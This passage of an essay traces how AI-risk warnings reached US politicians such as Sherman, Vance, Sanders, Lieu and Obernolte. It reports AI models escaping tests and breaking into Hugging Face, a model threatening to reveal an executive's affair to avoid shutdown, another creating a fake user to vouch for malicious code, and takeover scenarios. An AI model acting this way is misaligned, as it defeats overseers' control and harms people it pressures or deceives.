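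Most cases lack a record of earlier belief like this one, which shows that Sherman had little to learn from the book about the danger. Seven years before *Superintelligence* and eighteen before Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he already had the idea of self-improving machines and a reason to expect containment to fail. He had also compared the danger with nuclear weapons, as Musk later did in his tweet. Several campaigners were embarrassed that they had not heard of him. One said their movement had mostly ruled out political work, so nobody was looking for such a congressman, although others said some groups had been in touch with his office in recent years.

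*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a description of Rep. Sherman's bill from his office, cites the book's title as a summary of the risk and states that he developed the bill in consultation with Soares, the book's co-author. So the book, or at least Soares, contributed to the bill. Sherman might well have produced a similar bill without them, since his office also cites forecasts by Altman and others that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few years, as well as research in which AI models deceived, cheated and plotted murder. He already feared AI before these developments.

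The bill would authorise federal research grants and set up a programme of the same name at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the successor to the bureau that Congress put in charge of securing civilian computers after Reagan's directive. The programme would develop ways to monitor for and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and independent goals in AI systems. Sherman wants the government to do this because the companies have no commercial interest in it. His office says the little they spend on preventing harm goes to short-term problems such as privacy. It also says that the country spends trillions on defence against China and Russia, and should start spending a "few million" on defence against AI.

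Sherman's bill falls far short of the halt that Soares wants. His office says that the pause Musk and others called for in 2023 did not happen, and that no future pause is likely. So although Sherman recommends a book that argues for stopping, his bill assumes that nobody will. He may be right that a pause is politically unlikely. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a monitoring programme helps only if it persuades somebody to stop later.

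The emphasis on self-awareness departs from the book's argument in a different way. Sherman's office describes the danger as AI becoming a "creature" with its own objectives, but a system can pursue a goal, resist shutdown and copy itself without being aware of anything, so looking for consciousness is a poor way to look for danger. The other items on the list fit the book's argument much better. Scientists at NIST could give an AI model a chance to copy itself or disable its off switch and see what it does. They have no accepted test for self-awareness, and money spent on finding one would not go to the tests they can already run.

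Congress has not passed the bill, and Sherman's office gives no number for it. *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, from the House Science Committee Republicans, describes a package of AI bills that the committee approved in June 2026, on subjects including education, the reporting of flaws and the energy use of data centres. One of them directs NIST to write voluntary guidelines. Sherman's bill is not among those the Republicans name.

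### The vice-president reads *AI 2027*

JD Vance had more power to act than Sherman, and his earlier views are also on record. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, he told an international summit in Paris that "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." During the same visit, as Sunil recalls, he compared AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, a hero of the American Revolution, as a weapon that is dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones. The comparison allows for misuse of AI but not for loss of control, because a sword has no goals and cannot wait for a better moment to strike.

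On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), in which the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author. One of Douthat's first questions was when Skynet would be fully operational. A few days later Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance said, adding that he had not listened to the podcast. Vance volunteered this within weeks of *AI 2027*'s publication, and few cases have better evidence that a leader read a text. This also slightly favours the written word, since he read the paper but skipped the interview.

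Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way short of "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance replied that he did not know, partly because of the arms race. If America paused and China did not, he said, "then we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Readers of *AI 2027* have argued about this answer ever since. One critic called it proof of complete failure, arguing that a techno-thriller in which a Chinese competitor steals the technology and the American company must stay ahead was the wrong way to get the White House to take a pause seriously. Most readers, the critic said, would take the story as a warning about China, and only people who already cared about AI safety would notice that safety was the point. *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, includes a related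 charge, that *AI 2027* and similar scenarios "hyperstition" the race, or help bring it about by making people expect it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had anticipated this charge, and wrote in a footnote that they were not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped that what they described would not happen.

Another reader considered the answer an immense success. Washington had been preoccupied with competition against China for more than a decade, so *AI 2027* could hardly have given Vance the idea. This reader was surprised that a vice-president, asked about a pause, did not dismiss it at once but sensibly asked whether China would pause too. The critic replied that if politicians have to choose between a pause and beating China, the pause "loses 100 times out of 100".

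As the defender says, Vance wanted America to win before *AI 2027* existed. But the same order of events counts against giving the scenario much credit for his hesitation. Douthat raised the possibility of a pause, and he worded the question to exclude the version easiest to laugh at. "I don't know" is also what a careful politician says when a friendly interviewer asks about something his government has not decided. At most, one can say that in February Vance talked as if safety were a distraction, and that in May he treated an AI slipping out of control as a situation for which the government might need an answer.

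In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4 despite the warning signs because it fears that China will catch up, and everyone dies as a result. Vance read the scenario and then gave the same reasoning as his own, an irony that neither side makes much of. Perhaps he missed the point. He may equally have understood it and found no way out, because in the slowdown ending America has enough of a lead to stop for a while and still win, and a real vice-president cannot count on that.

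### What Vance has said and done since

Vance spoke often about AI in 2026 but rarely about loss of control. *Vance Echoes Pope Leo's Message on AI in AF Commencement Address* (Cella, 2026) describes a May speech at the Air Force Academy in which he urged the new officers to use new technology while keeping their moral clarity. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) quotes him as saying in that speech that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines." He also said that if humanity made it through the AI age successfully, the moral leadership of the pope and the Church would be a large part of the reason. On a Christian podcast in September, he said he saw "spiritual dark energy" in a burial ceremony for a retired AI model and thought it "kind of satanic" to ask AI for marital advice.

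Vance's policy was less pessimistic. In mid-September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, he told reporters that Americans should not be scared of anything. According to Sunil, he found it odd that the companies were begging for regulation and suspected "a bit of a Trojan horse". At the end of the month the White House announced an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes Vance promoting the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (IANS, 2026) has his fullest statement from that day. He said Americans imagine terminators seizing the nuclear weapons, and "that's just not gonna happen." He said the real dangers were careless developers and models that help hackers break into computer systems.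 He wanted to rely first on competition and existing product liability law, and to add to them only if they failed.

By December, Vance had changed the subject again. He warned that AI could produce extreme inequality and turn Americans into wage slaves, according to RIA Novosti's *Vance warned that AI could turn Americans into "wage slaves"* (2026). The same day, he accused the makers of nearly every major model of building in secular and progressive opinions, according to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026).

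All of this can be explained without *AI 2027*. Vance could see hacking already happening, and most of the rest is to be expected from a Catholic politician who distrusts Silicon Valley's values and takes its investment seriously. His remark about Skynet is less decisive than it looks, since the AI in *AI 2027* does not behave like Skynet either. A person could deny that terminators are coming and still fear an obliging system that nobody wants to switch off. If Vance has that fear, he has not made policy from it. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his views might translate into policy even on jobs, where he has been much more outspoken.

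Vance's public statements are also poor evidence of what he believes. *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (Global News, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the concerns as a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy" two weeks before Vance's Skynet remark, and vice-presidents do not contradict presidents on such matters. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, considers his "half-skeptical" manner an act, and a model for Republicans who want a future after Trump. Vance may think about *AI 2027* often in private. The public record establishes that he encountered it, but the only evidence that it affected his beliefs is one hesitant answer, and there is no evidence that he acted on it.

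### A sequel with an answer about China

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. Kokotajlo and his co-authors spent much of their effort on Vance's question of what happens if America pauses and China does not, whether or not they had him in mind.

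Their solution is a deal that neither side has to take on trust. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as an author, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them.
2. They trace the existing chips through customer records and the enormous power use of data centres. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5 per cent of them.
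3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds. They then use those systems, under guard, to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

The remaining 1.5 per cent of chips is the weak point. A government that had hidden them could train a dangerous AI in secret, which the authors calculate would take more than a decade. They therefore do not want the slowdown to last indefinitely. They also expect any treaty to weaken over time, as nuclear arms treaties have, and chips to improve until a small hidden laboratory could train such an AI. They want the delay to allow enough time for the research but end before the deal breaks down.

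Under the plan, the economy roughly doubles every year by the mid-2030s and only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Alexander reports that the authors moved the question of how to divide up the galaxies out of the main text because they worried it would put off policymakers in Washington.

The sequel is the best example of what a written argument can do that a film cannot. It gives a detailed reply to an objection that a reader in power had raised fourteen months earlier, with supplements on how to find hidden chips and verify what a data centre is doing. Someone who thinks the reply fails can say whether the problem is the tracing, the inspections or the Chinese government's willingness to sign.

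A good response to AI risk still depends on a leader who wants one. The scenario assumes a wise American president, and one reader who admired it objected to that assumption. Commenting on the announcement, the reader said the scenario takes for granted that politicians will by 2028 see AI as a race to superintelligence, inseparable from relations with China. Most politicians, the reader wrote, see these as two different subjects. The reader thought a frightened government was far more likely to take over the AI companies, an outcome the scenario omits. In *AI 2040*, a discussion that Tremlett (2026) opened the day after publication, the first reply came from someone who had always struggled to see whom such documents were for. Kokotajlo seems aware of this problem. He told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right course, "even if you think that your audience is probably not going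 to listen."

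## The view that a well-known speaker matters more than a story

Vance read *AI 2027* but skipped the interview with its lead author. Most politicians probably do the opposite, because an interview is short and an aide can sum it up in a sentence. People who think the speaker matters most don't see this as a loss. A senator can't check whether a superintelligence would resist shutdown, but can easily find out who is giving the warning, what they know and what they gain by it. A Nobel laureate who partly regrets his life's work is also much harder to laugh at than Skynet.

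A warning is most persuasive when giving it harms the speaker's own interests. Courts give weight to admissions that damage the witness who makes them, since few people make such admissions unless they are true. AI researchers who call AI dangerous cast doubt on their own careers, and those who resign to say so also lose a salary. Fame gets a warning into the news, but it is no reason to believe someone who knows little about the subject.

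### Hawking, Hinton and a single sentence

Stephen Hawking was a famous physicist but not an expert in AI. In December 2014 he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about his new communication software, which used a basic form of AI. He argued that an AI could redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. Newspapers quoted him alongside Musk and Gates, but there is no sign that any government acted on the interview.

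Geoffrey Hinton was well known and also had a story to tell. He did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, and had worked for Google since 2013. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that he had resigned to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that a part of him regretted his life's work. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) recounts how he then set out to persuade governments, companies and the public. On 8 October 2023 he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that AI systems might take over from humanity and that he could see no path that guaranteed safety.

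Officials acted soon after both interviews, but as with *Dead Reckoning*, the timing does not show that the interviews prompted them to. Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies three days after the first interview, but the White House could hardly have arranged the meeting in that time. Biden signed his order on AI 22 days after the second, when the White House had already been working on it for months.

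A one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 provides better evidence for this view. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Altman signed it, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament that September, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech in October. The 22-word statement contains no argument. It reached both leaders because of who had signed it, which is why campaign groups such as ControlAI still collect expert signatures to show to lawmakers.

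### What the senators heard from company heads

An official can also hear a speaker's words and miss their meaning. On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out the line from Altman's 2015 post about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind. The post was about human extinction, but Altman did not correct him and talked about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear.

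Two months later Blumenthal's subcommittee heard Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. According to the Press Herald, Amodei predicted that people could use AI to develop biological weapons within two or three years, and Bengio proposed controls like those on nuclear technology. By then politicians were citing such warnings as a reason to pass laws. Senator Josh Hawley drew a different lesson from what the company heads said. He was confident AI would be good for the companies, but less confident "about whether the people are going to be all right."

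### How Hinton's estimate reached the Capitol

Senator Bernie Sanders has used expert warnings more persistently than any other American politician, so a reader can trace particular words from an interview into his speeches and then into a bill.

Bernie Sanders's concern about AI began with jobs. In October 2025 he published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. He had already told the website Gizmodo that summer that very knowledgeable people feared losing control of AI, and that he had spoken to one of them that day. On 18 November he interviewed Hinton at Georgetown University. His Senate office's announcement, *Sanders and 'Godfather of AI' to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, advertised Hinton by his nickname and his Nobel Prize. The Hoya, the university's student newspaper, reports that much of the conversation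 was about workers and inequality.

Sanders soon cited Hinton in a *Guardian* article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. The article lists questions about AI that Congress must answer, with jobs near the top and the threat to human control of the planet last. Sanders makes this last danger familiar by recalling HAL, the computer that rebels in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He then lends it credibility by adding that Hinton "recently told me" it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans.

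The estimate that Sanders later quoted also came from an interview, in which Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. The programme's guest editor that day was Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor. Sanders quoted the estimate, without the thirty years, in his opening speech at a discussion he held at the Capitol in late April 2026. The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* shows that he built much of the speech from other people's words. He quoted Bengio, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, as well as the one-sentence statement and the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

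He did not quote them all carefully. He described the pause letter as the work of more than a thousand leading AI experts, "including people like Elon Musk", though Musk is an executive. He also cited Hassabis's prediction that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster, and concluded that it could have a hundred times the impact. Ten times as much change in a tenth of the time would be a hundred times the pace, but still ten times the impact.

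Sanders then asked whether people like Hinton were exaggerating. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, said they were "sugarcoating it" and that the risk was probably far above 20 per cent if AI remained unregulated. David Krueger of the University of Montreal put it above 50 per cent if nobody did anything. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, agreed that superintelligence was dangerous but gave no number, and also worried about people misunderstanding the AI they already had. Sanders asked the other Chinese guest, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, about international cooperation instead.

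The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sanders was asking two people whether warnings they had helped to arrange were overblown. Tegmark had organised the pause letter, and Krueger had initiated the one-sentence statement. Reagan's officials had the same problem in 1983, when a friend of the film's adviser vouched for the film. Nobody at the Capitol event spoke for the many researchers who think the danger is remote.

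The guests did give reasons, however. When Sanders asked how an AI could escape control, Krueger said, as Bostrom had, that a system with the wrong goal would resist shutdown. Tegmark described an experiment, done after Bostrom wrote, in which an AI learned that an executive was about to shut it down, discovered from his emails that he was having an affair, and threatened to tell his wife.

Most of the reported criticism was not about Hinton's estimate. The *Washington Post* called Sanders's idea of cooperating with China a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat was letting another country set the global standard. Sanders had invited the Chinese scientists to show that the concern was international, but their nationality gave his opponents something easier to attack than the estimate.

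### From predictions to admissions

In the summer of 2026, Sanders gained a stronger source than Hinton in the AI companies themselves. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their own models had escaped. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its safety procedures could not keep up, and Meta and OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt development if their models reached a critical level of danger without adequate safeguards. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on 10 August, Sanders (2026) quoted these promises and said that the moment to act on them "is here".

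On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules. In his Senate office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders accuses company leaders of pressing on with a technology that, by their own admission, they only partly understand and that is "escaping their control." Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* quotes a similar line from his post on X and calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders had relied on Hinton's predictions in April, but the September announcement relies on the companies' admissions and names no scientist.

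An admission is much harder to dismiss than a prediction, but Sanders overstated this one. The companies had acknowledged specific incidents in which certain models got out of tests, while "escaping their control" describes a general and continuing condition. Their promises were also conditional, and each company could reply that it had not reached the threshold by its own measure. But a voter with no opinion on extinction can still understand the demand that a company keep its word.

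It is hard to say how much of this Hinton caused. Sanders had heard about loss of control before he interviewed Hinton, and he already distrusted the billionaires who own the companies. But in the *Guardian* article the danger was the last of many questions, and nine or ten months later it was the subject of a bill. Hinton's warnings probably helped to make it a higher priority, though the Hugging Face breach probably contributed more.

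### A resignation and the bills already waiting

On 8 September 2026, five days after Sanders's announcement, the researcher Jacob Coxon said on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that its developers "earnestly believe" that AI could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC7, Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

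Coxon was not well known. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that his standing came from having worked inside both companies and from giving up his Anthropic shares. As an insider, he was also well placed to claim that AI researchers privately fear what they are building, which an outsider cannot easily know. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, promptly confirmed this in public.

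Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, responded by promoting his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Solender reports that Lieu was also privately urging his party's leaders to set up a select committee on AI.

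Lieu's bill was older than Coxon's post. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Ted Lieu's House office, 2026) is dated 23 July. Under the bill, the makers of the most powerful systems would have to remain able to slow them down or switch them off, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Virtualization Review (2026) traces the posted draft to 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach that Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, then cited in support of the bill. Coxon's post gave Lieu a new occasion to argue for a remedy he had already chosen. Moran read the same warnings and asked for prudence, writing that "we need AI to flourish".

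The post changed little else that autumn. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee, partly to spare their staff from having to learn about AI. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reports that Trump largely brushed off the concerns and said America must not fall behind China. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) describes Hawley and Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their own AI bill a week after the post. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus that day.

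Dozens of legislators answered Coxon within three days, though few people had heard of him. Governments did nothing about the warning from Hawking, one of the most famous scientists in the world, so fame cannot explain much of the difference. Expertise and sacrifice explain some of it, but Coxon also posted two months after AI models had broken into a real company's computers, and Hawking had no such event to point to.

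### Hinton and Christiano in Toronto

Paul Christiano has nearly every credential an official could ask for. He helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, which made modern chatbots possible. He advises the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, according to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026). In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, which *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026) lists as three consecutive evenings in Toronto, hosted by Hinton.

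*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's opening at length. Christiano saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be in charge and Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his figure for the next twelve months.

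Christiano also gave reasons. AI had produced a surge of mathematical results in October, and he expected that something similar could happen in AI research itself. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) retells Christiano's account of a safety test in which one of Anthropic's models posted malicious code to a public website. When a human obstructed it, the model created a fake user to vouch for the code. Hinton compared people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

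The headline of Wells's article says that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano's claim was weaker. He gave even odds of a takeover if one condition were met, and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die if a takeover happened. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of his audience, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability below one half. Wells quotes him accurately in the article, but a busy official may read only the headline.

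### Numbers without their reasons

Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent has the same problem. Krueger told Sanders that Hinton's own estimate is closer to 50 per cent, and that Hinton lowers it out of respect for experts who disagree. A senator who does not know this might average Hinton's figure with a sceptic's, and so count the sceptics' views twice. Quoting Hinton's and Christiano's estimates together as "the risk" also conflates different events, because Hinton's is for extinction over thirty years and Christiano's is for a takeover within three, which humanity might survive.

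The exact figure may matter less than it seems, because a government that took a 10 per cent chance of extinction seriously would do much the same about a 50 per cent chance. It might do something quite different about one chance in ten thousand, and experts dispute whether the risk is anywhere near 10 per cent. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, has called fears of a takeover ridiculous. Krueger told Sanders that most AI experts see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equally bad. In the largest survey, for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent gave that answer, depending on the wording, so Krueger's claim matches roughly the top of the range. The median answer to the main question was 5 per cent. A leader who relies on authority can therefore find a distinguished expert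 to support almost any conclusion, and has to go back to the arguments to choose between experts.

### Who gains from the alarm

Company heads have an obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and strict rules could keep smaller rivals out. Vance suspected such a "Trojan horse" in September. The objection is somewhat persuasive against Amodei, who told the Senate about biological weapons while running a company that had taken some $300 million from Google. It is weaker against Altman's 2015 post, which he wrote before he had an AI company to promote. It hardly applies to the reports of escaped models, since a company gains nothing by admitting that its software broke into another firm. It also doesn't explain the warnings of people who gave something up, although Hinton's sacrifice was modest because he was 75 and could afford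 to leave.

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made the broader accusation that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent a billion dollars to manufacture public distrust (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. As evidence of the effect, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents but only 39 per cent of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

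The funding is real and relevant to Sanders's panel. Buterin gave a fortune in cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark runs and which published the pause letter. Donors can pay for letters, events and staff, all of which help a warning reach a senator. But the poll does not show that the donors changed the public's mind. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement that many of the donors belong to, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which the donors don't talk about. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Sacks may once have shared that view. In April, Sanders read out a deleted tweet in which Sacks called artificial general intelligence "a potential successor species".

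### Skynet in the interviewer's question

An interview can combine the speaker's authority with the influence of films. Interviewers often mention films because their audience knows them. Douthat asked when Skynet would be operational before introducing Kokotajlo, whom he later called a "herald of the apocalypse". Speakers also bring up films. Hawking and three other scientists opened a newspaper article in May 2014 with *Transcendence*, a film about a man who uploads his mind to a computer, then warned that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction could be a terrible mistake.

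Kokotajlo himself compared AI to a call-centre worker who seems to want to solve the caller's problem but may care more about whatever determines his pay. An AI trained for impressive results might likewise learn to appear helpful while wanting something else. This comparison explains *AI 2027* much better than the one with Skynet, but anyone who listened to only the first minute heard about Skynet instead.

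## The view that science fiction discredits or distorts the warning

Critics of science fiction think an opening like Douthat's does harm, and they blame films for two different problems. Some say that an official who hears about AI escaping human control thinks of *The Terminator*, smiles and changes the subject before anyone has explained the argument, so the government does nothing. Others say that the official believes the warning but pictures an enemy with a will of its own, so the government prepares for the wrong threat.

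### Obernolte's red laser eyes

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has been making the same joke about killer robots since at least 2023. In *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, published on 16 May of that year, Obernolte (2023) wrote that people had long pictured the danger as "evil robots with red laser eyes" or as sentient computers starting a nuclear war. He wrote that the real risks were "far more abstract, but still equally concerning." According to a *Washington Post* profile, he had said this many times. The risks he named were data privacy, the market power of the big technology companies, cybercrime and AI's ability to predict and influence how people behave.

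By late 2024, Jay Obernolte was chairing the House of Representatives' task force on AI. In WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI*, he says that science fiction has "informed or misinformed" the public for decades, and that the average American, if asked about the worst case, would describe a *Terminator* film. His task force was looking at disinformation, national security, privacy and fraud. *Obernolte* (Urbach, 2026) quotes him as saying in February 2026 that the malicious uses of AI, taken together, were "probably just as consequential as an army of evil robots."

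Obernolte rejects the concern with some knowledge of the subject. He did graduate research on AI in Los Angeles until one of his video games became a hit and he left to run a company. His task force also held more than 15 hearings. The joke may matter more for its effect on his colleagues. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told the *Post* that Congress often legislates on things it doesn't understand, and that members look to a colleague they trust as an expert. A member who trusts Obernolte could take the joke as an expert's verdict and never ask what the argument was.

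His lists cover only people misusing AI and companies exploiting their position. They omit AI systems that act against the wishes of the people running them, which he mentions only in the joke about laser eyes. He also assured the *Post* that ChatGPT was not self-aware, comparing it to a parrot that repeats sentences without understanding them. That was a reasonable view of a chatbot in 2023. But self-awareness is what makes Skynet dangerous, and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it, so Obernolte was still judging danger by the standard of the film he had rejected.

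Despite the joke, in July 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest AI developers publish information about their models, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. In his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), he says the bill "will protect Americans from catastrophic risk". Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, mentions an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment.

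The escape may have changed his mind, but there are more ordinary explanations. The bill already existed as a draft, which another co-sponsor says he had supported so that they could improve it. It would also replace the states' differing rules on catastrophic risk with a single national standard, and Obernolte already wanted to limit state AI laws. In 2025 he led an unsuccessful attempt to suspend them for ten years. "Catastrophic risk" can also include a terrorist using an obedient AI, which is broadly consistent with the risks he listed earlier. He has not said that he now worries about loss of control, but he did write a bill to prevent catastrophes after three years of joking about robots.

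### Sacks prefers Orwell

Trump's adviser David Sacks also used *The Terminator* to describe what people should not worry about. In a podcast dated 3 November (a16z, *David Sacks*, 2025), he said the danger was closer to George Orwell's *1984*. In *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*, DeSoto quotes him describing "Orwellian AI" as AI that "lies to you", distorts its answers and rewrites history to suit whoever is in power.

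Sacks was replacing one piece of fiction with another, so if resembling fiction discredited a warning, his own would be discredited too. Orwell's novel is set in an invented country with a Ministry of Truth, but no one concludes from this that governments never falsify records. Sacks expected his listeners to recognise the danger more quickly because they knew the book.

He could reply that Orwell was describing methods that real governments had used, whereas nobody has encountered an AI like Skynet. That is fair, but the reply rests on the record of those governments, not on the merits of the novel. The two dangers are also more alike than he suggests. He fears an AI that deceives people on behalf of its owners, and *AI 2027* warns of one that deceives its owners as well. To prevent either, an official would need a way to tell whether a model's answers are honest.

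### Keeping fiction out of policy

An opinion piece published by Fox News argues that all comparisons with fictional AI should be kept out of policy. The writer notes that nobody cites novels in debates about tax law or makes policy for the magic in *Harry Potter*, and likens comparing real AI with fictional AI to comparing a teddy bear with a grizzly. The writer also warns that laws written to prevent film plots could deprive the country of the technology's benefits, citing a forecast that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

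The advice is reasonable, since a law needs better grounds than a film, but the writer's two examples don't show anyone ignoring it. The first is Biden's viewing of *Dead Reckoning*, yet the piece quotes Bruce Reed's full remark, including the part about Biden already being concerned. The second is Senator Blumenthal, whom the writer accuses of equating fiction with fact because he told a hearing in July 2023 that "The future is not science fiction or fantasy". Blumenthal was saying that the problem was real, not fictional. The comparison with a teddy bear has also become less persuasive since OpenAI's models broke into another company.

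Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours new technology, made a more careful objection in the 2023 *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*. Omaar criticised religious language rather than films. The investor Ian Hogarth had called superintelligence "God-like AI" in a widely shared newspaper article. Omaar argued that such phrases set up a familiar story, in which proud scientists meddle with something beyond them and bring on the apocalypse, and that this story takes the place of facts.

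She cites the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as a precedent. Physicists used it to find a particle that a popular book had nicknamed the "God particle", and newspapers published fears that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Some physicists encouraged this coverage, and a 2001 paper predicted that such colliders would be "black hole factories". The collider has run for years without causing any such disaster.

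However, physicists answered the fear with evidence rather than by pointing out how silly it sounded. They explained that for billions of years cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth with more energy than the collider produces, and the Earth is still here. Nobody has an equivalent reassurance about superintelligence, because it has never occurred in nature.

Despite the comparison, Omaar told the senators that the government should prepare, because experts disagreed about the danger and policymakers could not know which of them were right. She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which could also invite ridicule, since films about aliens are at least as common as films about robots. The institute would define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, devise tests for it and plan for when somebody built it.

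### Does resembling a film count against a warning?

People who use the joke seldom spell out the inference behind it. It would have to run roughly as follows:

1. The claim that AI could escape human control and kill people resembles the plot of *The Terminator*.
2. *The Terminator* is fiction.
3. Therefore the claim is probably false.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion follows only if we also assume that events resembling films are less likely than other events. That assumption is hard to defend as a general rule. Hackers could dial into military computers when *WarGames* opened, and a pandemic came nine years after *Contagion*.

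Probability theory allows a cleaner test. Let D be the claim that AI could escape control, and F the fact that Hollywood has made films in which it does. Then:

odds of D, knowing F = odds of D before × (probability of F if D is true ÷ probability of F if D is false)

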